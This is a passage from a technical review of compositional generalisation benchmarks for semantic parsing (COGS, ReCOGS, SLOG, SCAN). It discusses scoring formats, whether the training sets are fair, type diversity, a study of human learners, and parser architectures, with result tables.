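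Semantic exact match works for COGS because its formulas are simple lists of statements. Once formulas contain negation or nested quantifiers such as "there is" and "every", two formulas can be equivalent without having matching terms. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (Funakura, Kim and Mineshima, 2025) therefore uses an automated theorem prover to test for equivalence. A prediction counts as correct if the prover can derive the prediction and the reference formula from each other.

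They used sentences from SICK, a collection of English sentences for studying inference, rather than COGS. They had 2,392 sentences for training and 2,580 for testing, and a rule-based parser produced the formulas. They made a normalised version of the formulas by moving the quantifiers to the front, renumbering the variables from 1 and removing superfluous underscores. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and gave GPT-5 five examples in its prompt. The overlap score in the table gives partial credit for matching parts of a formula.

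| Model | Format | Exact match | Equivalent according to the prover | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Original | 10% | 19% | 54% |
| T5-Small | Normalised | 41% | 44% | 75% |
| T5-Base | Original | 32% | 63% | 87% |
| T5-Base | Normalised | 67% | 69% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | Normalised | 32% | 51% | 80% |

Normalisation more than doubled T5-Base's exact-match score, but the share of formulas with the right meaning rose by only about six percentage points, so most of the apparent improvement came from the change in notation. Normalisation also brought a real improvement for T5-Small, partly because the share of malformed formulas fell from 24% to under 2%.

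The overlap score errs in the opposite direction. It gives the same 50% to a formula that adds "high" to a jump and to one that turns the eater into the thing eaten. Semantic exact match avoids this because it gives no partial credit. A prover would probably add little on COGS, which contains neither negation nor "every", but would be valuable for a successor with a richer grammar.

### Reformatting until scores rise

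One reviewer of ReCOGS asked whether it would encourage "LF hacking", in which researchers keep changing the logical forms to raise scores. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but think such experiments can be useful. They argue that the generalisation test is not compromised if the new formulas are true in exactly the same situations as the old ones. Changes that consistently help may show which representations suit a model, and failures that persist in every format probably reflect a deeper limitation.

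Requiring equivalence is a good safeguard against formats that discard part of the meaning, but it does not stop researchers from choosing a format by its test score. In-distribution accuracy is close to 100% on both COGS and ReCOGS, so researchers looking for the best format have to compare generalisation scores. The format then becomes another setting, like a learning rate, that is tuned on the generalisation set. The highest score may also be due to chance. In the first experiment, the LSTM's scores on isolated names as subjects ranged from 65% to 88% across the four notations, but the confidence intervals overlap.

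The training data can also differ even when the formulas are equivalent. Two of Wu and colleagues' experiments added or altered training sentences, including some with a preposed object, which looks much like a modified subject until the model reaches the next noun. Such changes are a reasonable way to find out why a model fails, but they give it more help than the original training set does.

Researchers keep introducing new formats. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) turned COGS into a tagging task, in which the model labels the input words and a program converts the labels into a formula. Accuracy was much higher, partly because tagging pushes the model to produce an output of the right length. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) regenerates COGS with a slightly modified logical form. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without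 Hand-Written Rules* (2026) scores its parser on COGS by "type exact match", and reports 100% on all 18 lexical cases but 0% on modified subjects. Results are easier to interpret when researchers who introduce a format also run the same baseline on the original COGS and score both versions for meaning.

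## Whether the training data support the expected answer

Giving the Transformer practice with unfamiliar position numbers raised its score on modified subjects from 0% to about 20%, which leaves most of the failure unexplained. The training data may also give a learner too little evidence for the expected answer. In the training set, every PP modifier belongs to an object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". Wu and colleagues point out that a learner could reasonably conclude that such phrases occur only on objects, since natural languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways. They suggest that the test may be unfair, though they still think it is worth running. If it is unfair, a score of zero on sentences like "The cake on the table burned" is poor evidence of a defect in the model.

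### A definition of a fair training set

The idea of fairness comes from Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They consider tasks whose answers are computed step by step up a tree, like the value of an arithmetic expression. At each step, a function takes the results from the step below and produces a new one. They imagine a very simple learner that is given the tree and the correct result at every step, and records in a table each function's output for each input it is shown. A training set is fair if this learner ends up with a perfect solution, which happens if the training examples include every input that each function can receive.

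Their illustration uses eight logical formulas made from the truth values T and F. The symbol ⇒ means "if … then", ¬ reverses a truth value, and ε leaves it unchanged. Four of the eight formulas are enough for training:

| Training formula | Input to ¬ or ε | Inputs to ⇒ |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | ε receives F | T and F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬ receives F | T and T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬ receives T | F and F |
| F ⇒ εT | ε receives T | F and T |

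The learner can now evaluate T ⇒ ¬T, which is not in the table. It knows from F ⇒ ¬T that ¬T is F, and from T ⇒ εF the value of ⇒ for T and F. If no training formula contained ¬T, the training data would not determine the value of ¬T.

A network can fail even when its training set is fair, meaning that it contains everything a simple learner needs for the task. Geiger and colleagues built a fair dataset for deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing would give 33%. Two networks whose structure followed the tree of the task scored 80% and 90%. Because the dataset was fair, these failures can be attributed to the networks.

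Whether COGS is a fair test depends on what counts as an input. On a literal reading, both the structural and the lexical cases are unfair, because in training the function that combines a subject with a verb phrase never receives "the cake on the table", and the function that combines a verb with its object never receives "the hedgehog". Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, read the definition more loosely. A new noun is a fair test because its logical form has the same shape as those of other nouns, whereas "the cake on the table" has an extra modifier term that no subject has in training. On this reading, all three structural cases in COGS are unfair.

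One could go further and treat every noun phrase as picking out a thing, just as ⇒ receives a truth value regardless of how it was computed. Modified subjects would then be fair as well. The definition can be used to judge fairness only after someone has decided which phrases count as the same kind of input, which is what a COGS model has to learn.

### The argument that the task is ill-posed

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that the training data leave the expected answer ambiguous or even contradict it. They compare subjects modified by a prepositional phrase with the name "Paula", which occurs in training only in isolation. To use "Paula" in a sentence, a model needs to infer that it is a name like "Emma". The logical form of "Paula" is evidence for this, and other names appear in training as both subjects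 and objects. But no subject in training contains a prepositional phrase, so the model has no example to follow for modified subjects.

English adjectives show how training data can leave the expected answer ambiguous. English allows both "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but it allows "the cat is asleep" and not "the asleep cat". A learner that has seen an adjective only after "is" cannot tell whether it can also come before a noun.

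Jabbar and colleagues then altered the training data of ReCOGS and retrained a small Transformer after each change.

| Change to the training data | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paula" has a logical form like a verb's | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 3% |
| "Paula" has a logical form like a verb's | "Paula" as object | 81% | 19% |
| No name occurs as a subject | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 22% |
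| No name occurs as a subject | "Paula" as object | 81% | 40% |
| No name occurs as an object | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 85% |
| No name occurs as an object | "Paula" as object | 81% | 62% |
| Some subjects have a modifier with "beside" | PP modifiers on subjects | 4% | 87% |

The verb-like logical form shows how the model recognises "Paula" as a name. Removing all names from subject position lowers accuracy by 70 points. The name task then resembles the modifier task, because a whole category is missing from that position. Adding subjects modified by "beside" phrases makes the modifier task more like the name task. Phrases with "in" and "on" still modify only objects in training, but the model extends the pattern to them.

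These are large effects, though Jabbar and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds. But even when no name had been an object in training, the model got 62% of the sentences with "Paula" as an object right. Common nouns still occurred in both positions, and ReCOGS gives them the same kind of logical form as names, so the model could probably generalise from them. A gap in the training data for one category seems to reduce accuracy less when the data for a similar category are complete.

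Moisio and colleagues object that the "beside" experiment turns the structural case into a lexical one, because a model that has seen a PP modify a subject only has to accept other prepositions there. In their view, the experiments show that modified subjects are harder than simple ones like "Paula", which nobody disputes, but do not settle whether the task is well-posed.

Jabbar and colleagues also trained a small network on the English sentences alone to predict a hidden word from the words around it. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a word. Surprisal for the most likely preposition averaged 0.89 in sentences like "Emma ate the cake … the table" and 5.35 in sentences like "The cake … the table burned". The network had learned that prepositions do not follow subjects, which is true of the training data. However, it is possible to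 understand a sentence one finds unexpected. Yao and Koller had concluded from the internal states of their models that the encoder represents the new structure but the decoder fails to use it. Jabbar and colleagues acknowledge that their result is in tension with this conclusion.

A COGS model receives "The cake on the table burned" and has to work out what burned, not judge whether subjects may have modifiers. Training examples such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate" support the cake, since the thing eaten is the first noun of the phrase. However, whenever a subject precedes its verb in training, it is also the nearest noun before that verb, which suggests that the table burned. Both patterns hold throughout the training set and first conflict in the test. In most of the simple errors that Bruns examined, the model chose the nearest noun. The data are therefore ambiguous, as Jabbar and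 colleagues claim, but "contradicted" is too strong, because no training example is incompatible with the expected answer.

One proposal is that designers of future benchmarks explain in advance how a learner could get from the training data to the expected answer. The same proposal would let researchers build in the assumption that subjects and objects are both noun phrases, or use pretrained models, whose training text includes modified subjects in ordinary English.

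### Participial phrases on subjects and objects

Wu and colleagues' main evidence for blaming position numbers came from an experiment that added a new kind of modifier, participial phrases, to 15% of the training examples, on both subjects and objects. In the logical form of "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", for instance, the term `leaf.acl.paint(x_1, x_4)` links the leaf to the spaceship. The label `acl` marks a participial phrase, as `nmod` marks a prepositional one. Such sentences give the model practice in writing modifier terms with low position numbers. The Transformer's accuracy on PP modifiers of subjects rose from 0% to 24.7%, and the LSTM's from 0% to 54.9%. In an easier version, where both kinds of phrase had the label `nmod`, the Transformer scored 82.7% and the LSTM 88.7%.

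Moisio and colleagues doubted that the position numbers were responsible. Only the participial phrases on subjects supply the missing low numbers, so if the numbers were what mattered, those phrases should help just as much without the ones on objects. They repeated the Transformer experiment both ways:

| Participial phrases in training | Label | Accuracy on PP modifiers of subjects |
|---|---|---|
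| None | – | 0.0% |
| On subjects and objects | `acl` | 32.0% (± 17.6) |
| On subjects only | `acl` | 0.2% (± 0.4) |
| On subjects and objects | `nmod` | 83.8% (± 1.5) |
| On subjects only | `nmod` | 81.8% (± 4.0) |

With the label `acl`, removing participial phrases from objects eliminated the gain, even though the model still saw subject modifiers with low numbers. The low numbers therefore cannot explain the 32%. When participial phrases occur only on subjects and prepositional phrases only on objects, a model can treat them as two unrelated patterns. Seeing participial phrases on both gives it evidence that the same kind of phrase can appear in either position.

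The shared label instead makes "painting" look like another preposition, so the training data in effect already include the tested structure on subjects. This is why leaving out the object phrases makes almost no difference in this version.

Position numbers still have some effect, because moving objects to the front of the sentence also helped, even though this added no new kind of modifier.

### Type diversity

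Moisio and colleagues developed a more general hypothesis from the participial experiment. They define the type diversity of a kind of phrase as the number of constructors in the training data that can build it, where a constructor is roughly a grammar rule. One constructor builds "a cat" and "the mice", and another builds "a cat on a mat". Putting new words into an existing structure does not add to the diversity of noun phrases. For a class of words such as verbs, each word counts as a constructor.

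The original COGS training set has only three constructors for noun phrases (names, simple common nouns, and nouns with a PP modifier), whereas its word classes have between 20 and about 400 members. Moisio and colleagues argue that this difference, rather than any inherent weakness of Transformers, makes structural generalisation harder than lexical generalisation. Training on hundreds of nouns that behave alike supports treating a new noun the same way, but the training set contains very few kinds of noun phrase from which to generalise to a new kind. Patel and colleagues had similarly found that models could handle "jump" in SCAN once the training set contained more verbs.

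To test the hypothesis, they generated new versions of COGS whose training data had more kinds of noun phrase but no prepositional phrases on subjects. They trained Transformers on each version with 12 random seeds. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Addition to the training data | Accuracy on PP modifiers of subjects | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None, but enlarged to match the biggest version | 1.7% | 1.7 points |
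| Participial phrases on subjects | 6.2% | 4.3 points |
| Participial phrases on objects | 16.8% | 8.5 points |
| Adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 points |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% | 18.2 points |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% | 12.7 points |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 points |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% | 1.9 points |

The additions increase the training data from about 1.7 to 2.7 million tokens, so Moisio and colleagues checked whether size alone could explain the gains. They enlarged the basic version by the same amount, swapping words in existing sentences for others of the same class. Accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%, so size was not the cause. The added verb tenses are another control, because they increase variety without adding kinds of noun phrase. Accuracy rose four points when they were added, which is less than one standard error.

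The table is strong evidence that variety in the training data matters, but it shows less clearly which kind of variety matters. Participial phrases and relative clauses can separate a subject from its verb, so they also teach the model that the noun nearest the verb may not be its subject. Adjectives and plurals do not separate the two, yet accuracy rose by 9 points when Moisio and colleagues added adjectives and by 14 when they added plurals. Each gain is about two standard errors, so these results moderately support the broader hypothesis. The additions came in a fixed order, so the gain from each one does not show how much it would help by itself.

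The last step also needs some caution. The artificial phrases look like "the dog a2 a deck", where "a2" is an invented word with its own label in the logical form. Like prepositional phrases, they consist of a noun followed by a linking word and another noun, so the model has much less generalising to do. With natural constructions alone, it reached 73%.

None of these training sets rules out the hypothesis that prepositional phrases modify only objects. Under the loose reading of Geiger and colleagues' definition, every row of the table is equally unfair, yet accuracy ranges from under 2% to over 92%. A model can therefore reach the expected answer even when the training data don't logically determine it. Moisio and colleagues also point out that Geiger and colleagues defined a property *sufficient* for fairness but called it a "minimal requirement", which would make it necessary.

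The two sides disagree less about the original dataset than their wording suggests. Jabbar and colleagues call the task ill-posed, while Moisio and colleagues call its noun phrases unnaturally uniform. On either view, the zero accuracy on modified subjects results partly from how Kim and Linzen built the training set, and is weak evidence that the Transformer has a fixed limit.

### The same effect in SCAN and SLOG

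In COGS, word classes and kinds of noun phrase differ in many ways besides their number, so Moisio and colleagues turned to SCAN, where they could vary the diversity of three levels separately. The lowest level is the verb. The next is the way a verb combines with a direction, such as "opposite" in "jump opposite right", which means turn right twice and then jump. The highest level is made up of invented commands that repeat or reorder three such phrases.

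At each level, the study held out one item, which the training set introduced with a single simple example. It then added new verbs (five settings, from 0 to 90), new combinations (six settings, from 0 to 90) and new commands (four settings, from 0 to 16). This gave 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 training sets of roughly equal size, and the study trained 14 Transformers on each. Accuracy on the held-out item was 0% to 3% when the level under test had little diversity and 60% to 90% when it had high diversity. The pattern was much the same for the held-out verb as for the two held-out structures.

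More diversity at the other levels did not always help. With 10 added verbs, raising the number of combinations from 0 to 90 improved accuracy on the held-out verb from 3% to 14%. With 90 added verbs, the same increase lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%, perhaps because each item had fewer examples in a training set of fixed size.

The SCAN experiments are well controlled, but their structural cases are easier to recognise than those in COGS. A single word such as "opposite" marks each structure, and the model gets one example of how the held-out structure works. Learning that structure is therefore quite similar to learning a new word.

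The gain was smaller on SLOG, Li and colleagues' extension of COGS. Average accuracy on the cases that Moisio and colleagues included rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of more diverse noun phrases but partly because of changes to the logical form. Accuracy on PP modifiers of subjects rose from near zero to about 35%, but accuracy on relative clauses modifying subjects reached only 1.8%. Counting constructors evidently does not capture everything that makes a structure hard. Moisio and colleagues used only Transformers, with one group of settings per experiment, and they do not claim that enough diversity would bring accuracy to 100%.

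### The conflict with compound divergence

The SCAN results seem to contradict what Keysers and colleagues found on CFQ, where accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence (correlations of 0.94 for verbs, 0.96 for combinations and 0.89 for commands).

On CFQ, the divergence rises as the test questions contain more combinations that are rare or absent in training. In the SCAN variants, it rises instead because the training set gains material that the unchanged test does not contain.

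A made-up example shows why the measure treats both alike. Suppose new constructions that never occur in the test are added until they make up half of the training data. Everything else then has half its previous share of that data, so the Chernoff coefficient for compounds is multiplied by 0.5^0.1, or about 0.93. A compound divergence of 0.30 becomes 0.35, even though the test is no further from the old training examples than before. For atoms, the factor is 0.5^0.5, or about 0.71, so a divergence of 0.02 becomes 0.31.

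Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure of difficulty. This is a fair criticism of the broad claim that compound divergence captures the core of the problem. But the original finding still holds, because Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02, while in the SCAN variants atom divergence rises along with compound divergence.

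### How people fill the same gap

Moisio and colleagues also defend the modifier test by arguing that people can understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never seen before. But adult readers have seen many other structures, and even children do not face the gap in COGS. Kim and Linzen searched a collection of speech addressed to children and found 13 statements with a PP modifier on the subject and over 100 with one on the object. They also found many fragments such as "a disk from a game", which show that a noun and its modifier can form a unit by themselves.

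In *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, Kim and Smolensky (2024) therefore gave people a language with the same kind of gap. Its eight invented words were five nouns for shapes, two verbs, and an adjective that followed its noun. The verb came first, then the subject, then the object, so that the language would differ from English, every participant's native language.

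Participants watched short videos, such as one of a circle hitting a star, and typed a description of each. In training they saw 20 examples, with corrections, and the adjective modified only the grammatical object. They then described 14 videos without feedback. Five came from the training set, five were new but required a familiar structure, and four required an adjective on the subject. Kim and Smolensky analysed only the participants who got all five repeated videos right.

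In the first experiment the adjective meant "blue". English speakers might carry over phrases like "the blue star", so in the second experiment the adjective meant that a shape cracked because of the collision. English can express such a result with an adjective next to an object, as in "wiped the table clean", but not in the same way for a subject.

| | "Blue" | "Cracked as a result" |
|---|---|---|
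| Participants | 68 | 112 |
| Learned the training examples | 26 | 55 |
| Expected answers, familiar structure | 98% | 94% |
| Expected answers, adjective on the subject | 88% | 68% |
| Learners who always put the adjective on the subject as expected | 22 | 27 |

In the second experiment, only seven of the 55 successful learners never put the adjective on a subject. Most people therefore preferred the general rule, although the training examples also fitted a narrower one that excluded subjects. Kim and Smolensky argue that the data in such a test should be ambiguous, because ambiguous data reveal which rule a learner favours. If people favour the general rule, it is fair to expect the same of a model meant to generalise as people do.

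Jabbar and colleagues reply that the participants had a lifetime of experience with language, while COGS models usually start from random weights. They also question the second experiment, because a participant who took the adjective to mean "broken" could have been saying "the broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. The participants' explanations do not rule this out, since many gave meanings such as "broken" or "break".

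The task may also have encouraged the general rule. Someone who sees a blue circle hit a star has a reason to mention the colour, because the description is less complete without it. The language has only one word for that colour. COGS models, by contrast, interpret sentences and do not choose what to express. The experiment also used adjectives, because only 10% of pilot participants learned a version with prepositional phrases.

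The results support Kim and Linzen's choice of expected answer, because adults leaned towards it when the data allowed both rules. They are weaker evidence that a network should reach that answer from the COGS training set alone, because the experiment could not separate the participants' general learning habits from their knowledge of English.

### Which distinctions a learner has to ignore

Every argument about fairness depends on which things a learner treats as the same. Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, measure this without training a model. They give each word in a COGS sentence an address, the sequence of labels that leads to it in the logical form. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", "cake" has the address `theme` and "plate" has the address `theme.nmod_on`.

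A test sentence counts as covered if its pattern of addresses occurs in the training data and each of its words occurs there at the same address. Maeda and colleagues then merge certain addresses and count how many more test sentences the training data cover.

| Distinctions dropped | Modified subjects | Seven cases that move a noun to a new role | Five cases with isolated words |
|---|---|---|---|
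| None | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| All but the last label of each address | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Also between agent, theme and recipient | 92.0% | 99.8–100% | 0% |
| Also between words of the same broad class | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |

A learner that ignores the difference between agents and themes can use "hedgehog" in a new role, and can handle most of the modified subjects the same way. By this measure, the modifier case needs no stronger assumption than seven of the lexical cases. This counts against Jabbar and colleagues' claim that the modifier case is fundamentally different from the lexical cases, at least for those seven. "Paula" needs a different assumption, that words of the same class are interchangeable.

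Maeda and colleagues start from the correct logical forms, whereas a model has to infer them from word order, where the nearest noun can mislead it. They also chose the mergers by hand, and a merger can be too broad. Treating "in", "on" and "beside" as equivalent, along with other broad groupings, raises coverage of deeper PP nesting from 22% to 98.5%, but leaves only two distinct sentence patterns in the whole training set. Coverage shows which assumptions would be enough to support the expected answer, but not whether a learner has any reason to make them.

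Two parsers show the difference between having the right category and having to learn it. The parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* scores 0% on modified subjects in COGS because, according to the paper, training never includes the step that joins a modified noun phrase to a verb on its right. The parser in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) instead has a single built-in category for prepositional phrases that modify either subject or object nouns. With a pretrained encoder, it gets 92.8% of the modified subjects in SLOG right.

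## Which models generalise to new structures

Almost every system that does well on the structural cases of COGS has information about how phrases combine built into its design or training data. Sequence-to-sequence models without such help have improved mainly on the lexical cases. Either a Transformer cannot represent the rules that the structural cases require, or it can but does not learn them from the training set.

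### Sequence-to-sequence models with additions

Several researchers kept the sequence-to-sequence design and changed one part of it. In 2021, Akyürek and Andreas added a lexicon that links input words directly to output symbols. Zheng and Lapata modified the encoder so that its representation of the sentence changes as the decoder writes the formula. Conklin and colleagues, whose scores varied widely with the random seed, used meta-learning. Yao and Koller list the results by type of case:

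| Model | Main change | Exposures per word | Lexical cases | Modified subjects | Deeper sentential complements | Deeper PP nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Linzen's Transformer | None | 100 | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conklin and colleagues | Meta-learning | 100 | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Csordás and colleagues | Longer training, other settings | 1 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Akyürek and Andreas | Lexicon | 1 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
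| Zheng and Lapata | Modified encoder | 1 | 99% | 0% | 12% | 39% |

The most common lexical error in Kim and Linzen's experiments was writing a familiar word such as `director` where the sentence has "shark". A lexicon helps with this error, but it does not help a model decide which noun belongs with which verb when a phrase appears in a new place. An ordinary Transformer avoids lexical errors about as well after long training. Zheng and Lapata's model is the only one in the table with a clear gain on structural cases, and that gain comes entirely from the depth cases.

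Qiu and colleagues reached 100% on every case in a different way. They learned a grammar from the training data, used it to generate more sentences and formulas, and trained T5 on the enlarged set. The new examples included deeper nesting, and one of Qiu's co-authors told Yao and Koller that T5 did not generalise beyond the depth of those examples. The generalisation to greater depth therefore came from the grammar rather than from T5.

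### How the AM parser builds a formula

The AM parser combines a neural network with a fixed set of rules. Groschwitz and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for parsing ordinary English, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* describes its adaptation to COGS. The parser represents a sentence's meaning as a graph, with nodes for things and events and labelled arrows for the relations between them.

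Take "The cake on the table burned". The network first assigns a small piece of graph to each word:

| Word | Piece of graph |
|---|---|
| burned | A `burn` node with a `theme` arrow to an empty slot |
| cake | A `cake` node |
| table | A `table` node |
| on | An `on` node with arrows to two empty slots, one for the noun it modifies and one for the noun that follows it |
| the (twice) | A `the` node with an arrow to an empty slot for its noun |

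Each piece has a type, which records its empty slots. The network also predicts which words to link and which of two operations to use for each link. *Apply* fills an empty slot with another piece, and *Modify* attaches a piece to a node as a modifier. The correct steps for this sentence are:

1. Modify attaches "the" to "table", and Apply puts the result into the second slot of "on".
2. Modify attaches "on the table" to "cake", along with the other "the".
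3. Apply puts "cake", with everything attached to it, into the theme slot of "burned".

A program with no learned parts carries out these steps and converts the finished graph into the COGS formula, in which the term `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)` makes the cake the thing that burned.

Step 3 would be the same for "The cake burned", so a modified subject does not require a new operation. But the network still has to identify the subject of "burned", and it can make the same mistake as a Transformer. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", the parser typically selects the nearest noun, "house", as the subject of "screamed" instead of "baby".

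The parser's scores depend heavily on the number of exposure examples and on whether it uses word representations from BERT:

| Version | Exposures per word | Lexical cases | Modified subjects | Deeper sentential complements | Deeper PP nesting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without BERT | 1 | 61% | 26% | 100% | 98% | 63% |
| With BERT | 1 | 76% | 72% | 100% | 97% | 78% |
| With BERT | 100 | 99% | 78% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

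The often-cited 98% comes from the enlarged training set. On the standard set, the version with BERT scores 78% overall, slightly below the 81% of an ordinary Transformer after long training. But the BERT version averages 90% on the structural cases, while the Transformer averages zero.

On the standard training set, the parser's lexical errors resemble those of the early LSTMs. It usually finds the right formula but inserts a related word, such as `Emma` instead of `Charlie`. The parser has about 11 million trainable weights, roughly as many as Kim and Linzen's models, so size does not explain its success on the structural cases. BERT does not fully explain that success either, since the parser still averages 75% on those cases without BERT.

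All three versions in the table also use the distance between words to decide which words to link. Without this feature, the version with BERT and 100 exposures scores 41% on deeper PP nesting instead of 99%. A noun can take any number of modifiers, so the rules allow "on the floor" to attach to any earlier noun, but in COGS it always modifies the noun just before it. Nested "that" clauses do not have this problem, because a verb such as "said" has only one slot for a clause. The parser scores 100% on them with or without the distance feature.

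Liu and colleagues' LeAR, another parser that combines meanings along a tree, does even better with one exposure per word, scoring 99% overall and 93% on modified subjects. But LeAR doesn't distinguish "a" from "the", which makes its task somewhat easier.

### Seventeen structural cases in SLOG

COGS has only three structural cases, so it cannot show how widely a parser's success extends. SLOG has 17, including versions of the original three, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Six cases vary the depth of nesting, four put modified nouns in new roles, and two put a gap in a new position. A gap is an empty place in a sentence that a word elsewhere fills in meaning. For example, "the dog that Max held" has a gap after "held", and the dog is the thing held. The remaining five cases are new kinds of question, such as "What did Emma give to the cat?"

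Li and colleagues sort the terms and renumber the variables before comparing an output with the reference, so harmless differences in notation do not count as errors. The AM parser averaged 70.8% accuracy. A Transformer trained from scratch averaged 27.1%, and neither of two pretrained Transformers exceeded 40.6%.

The depth cases separate depth from length better than those in COGS. The training set contains depths 0 to 2 and depth 4, and the test covers depth 3 and depths 5 to 12. Some of the deeper sentences have formulas within the training maximum of 229 tokens. On these, the Transformer trained from scratch scored 29% for prepositional phrases, 3% for "that" clauses and 0% for centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "the cat that the dog chased slept". On longer formulas it scored 0% for all three. Excessive length was therefore enough to make it fail, but it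 also did poorly on new depths at familiar lengths. The AM parser averaged 100% in all of these comparisons.

SLOG also shows that "modifiers in a new role" covers tasks of very different difficulty. All four sentences below have a modifier in a role where the training sentences never put one:

| Test sentence | Transformer from scratch | AM parser |
|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on a mat. | 95.5% | 93.6% |
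| Emma gave a fish to a cat on a mat. | 22.9% | 100% |
| Emma gave a cat on a mat a fish. | 4.5% | 77.9% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0% | 57.6% |

Two shortcuts would explain the Transformer's scores. Li and colleagues found signs that it attaches modifiers to the first noun after the verb, which is usually correct in training. This gives the right answer for the first sentence, but in the second it wrongly puts the fish on the mat. The Transformer also tends to link verbs to nearby nouns. In the last two sentences, "mat" comes between the verb and a noun that belongs with it.

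The training set includes 100 standalone phrases like "the cat on the table" to show that modified nouns need not be objects and can have low position numbers. The Transformer still scored zero on modified subjects. These phrases may be too few among 32,755 examples to have much effect, but the result makes it harder to attribute that score to position numbers or strict scoring alone.

The AM parser scores 0% on questions such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because the version Li and colleagues used cannot build trees with crossing links, and the link from "saw" to "what" has to cross another. On some other questions, its accuracy ranges from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed, because the network has to choose graph pieces that are rare in the training data. Built-in rules help with new structures only if they cover those structures and the network chooses the right pieces.

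### Learning how to combine words

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, published in April 2026, replaces the AM parser's fixed operations with a learned component. BERT represents each word, and the system drops function words such as "the". It then reduces each remaining representation to one of 32 codes, which removes most of the information about the rest of the sentence. These codes become the starting states of a neural cellular automaton, a row of cells that all follow the same learned update rule. At each step, the rule updates each cell from its own state and its two neighbours' states. After up to 60 steps, the system reads a grammatical type from each cell.

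This system averages 67.3% on SLOG, close to the AM parser, and its score varies by only 0.2 points between seeds. It scores 100% on nine cases in every run and over 99% on two more. It scores 0% on four of the other six.

However, the title overstates how much the system learns. The system's designer defined the grammatical types by hand. Fixed rules for merging those types turn the correct formulas into training targets and turn the system's output back into formulas. The automaton therefore learns to imitate a hand-written grammar, which is easier than discovering one from sentences and formulas alone.

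The paper also describes SLOG's training set as identical to that of COGS, with no relative clauses or questions, and Wei repeats this in the July paper on directionality. But Li and colleagues, who built SLOG, say its training set includes relative clauses on direct objects, as in "Noah saw the cat that froze", and questions with simple transitive verbs, such as "What did Emma see?" The sizes also differ, with 32,755 examples in SLOG and 24,155 in COGS.

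The mistake does not affect the scores, because both systems used the SLOG training set, but it undermines one of the April paper's explanations. The paper attributes failures on questions about objects to the absence of such questions from training, yet the training set includes questions like "What did Emma see?" It lacks only narrower kinds, such as object questions with "give" or questions about something inside a "that" clause. Some failures, such as those on "What did the cat on a table see?", may instead occur because the subject has a modifier, which the system cannot handle in statements either.

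Wei's July system returns to fixed rules. It uses 37 hand-written rules to specify whether a word combines with something on its left or right, and a network only has to label the words. The comparison below shows these designs' different strengths. All three parsers use BERT.

| SLOG case | Transformer from scratch | AM parser | April 2026 system | July 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP nesting, depths 5–12 | 13.1% | 100% | 100% | 94.3% |
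| "That" clauses, depths 5–12 | 0.9% | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| PP modifiers on subjects | 0.0% | 57.6% | 0.0% | 92.8% |
| Relative clauses on subjects | 0.0% | 55.8% | 4.7% | 61.9% |
| Relative clauses with an indirect-object gap | 4.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Questions reaching into a "that" clause | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.4% |
| All 17 cases | 27.1% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 75.9% |

Wei attributes the July system's advantage over the AM parser to direction, because the July system does better on all five cases that move a modifier or a gap and worse on all six depth cases. The results fit this explanation, but the systems also differ in how they train and in how they turn labels into formulas. As Wei acknowledges, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of direction.

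The July system reaches 90.7%, the highest of these SLOG scores, with a larger pretrained encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large. Wei fixed the training length in advance and did not use a validation set to choose checkpoints. However, Wei tried nine encoders, and 90.7% is the best of their scores on the test itself. The other eight scored between 69.8% and 79.9%.

### What a Transformer can represent

Bruns showed that a Transformer can represent a nearly complete solution to ReCOGS_pos, the version of ReCOGS that keeps the position numbers. Bruns wrote the solution in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. A compiler can turn RASP programs into network weights.

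The program begins with a table that lists the possible parts of speech of each word. It then compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by "was", a verb, "by" and another noun phrase. The matching pattern determines which noun is the agent and which is the theme. The program skips any noun that follows a preposition, so in "The cake on the table burned" it does not label the table as the thing that burned. It writes one token of the formula, then runs again with the output so far. This loop lets it handle nested phrases one after another.

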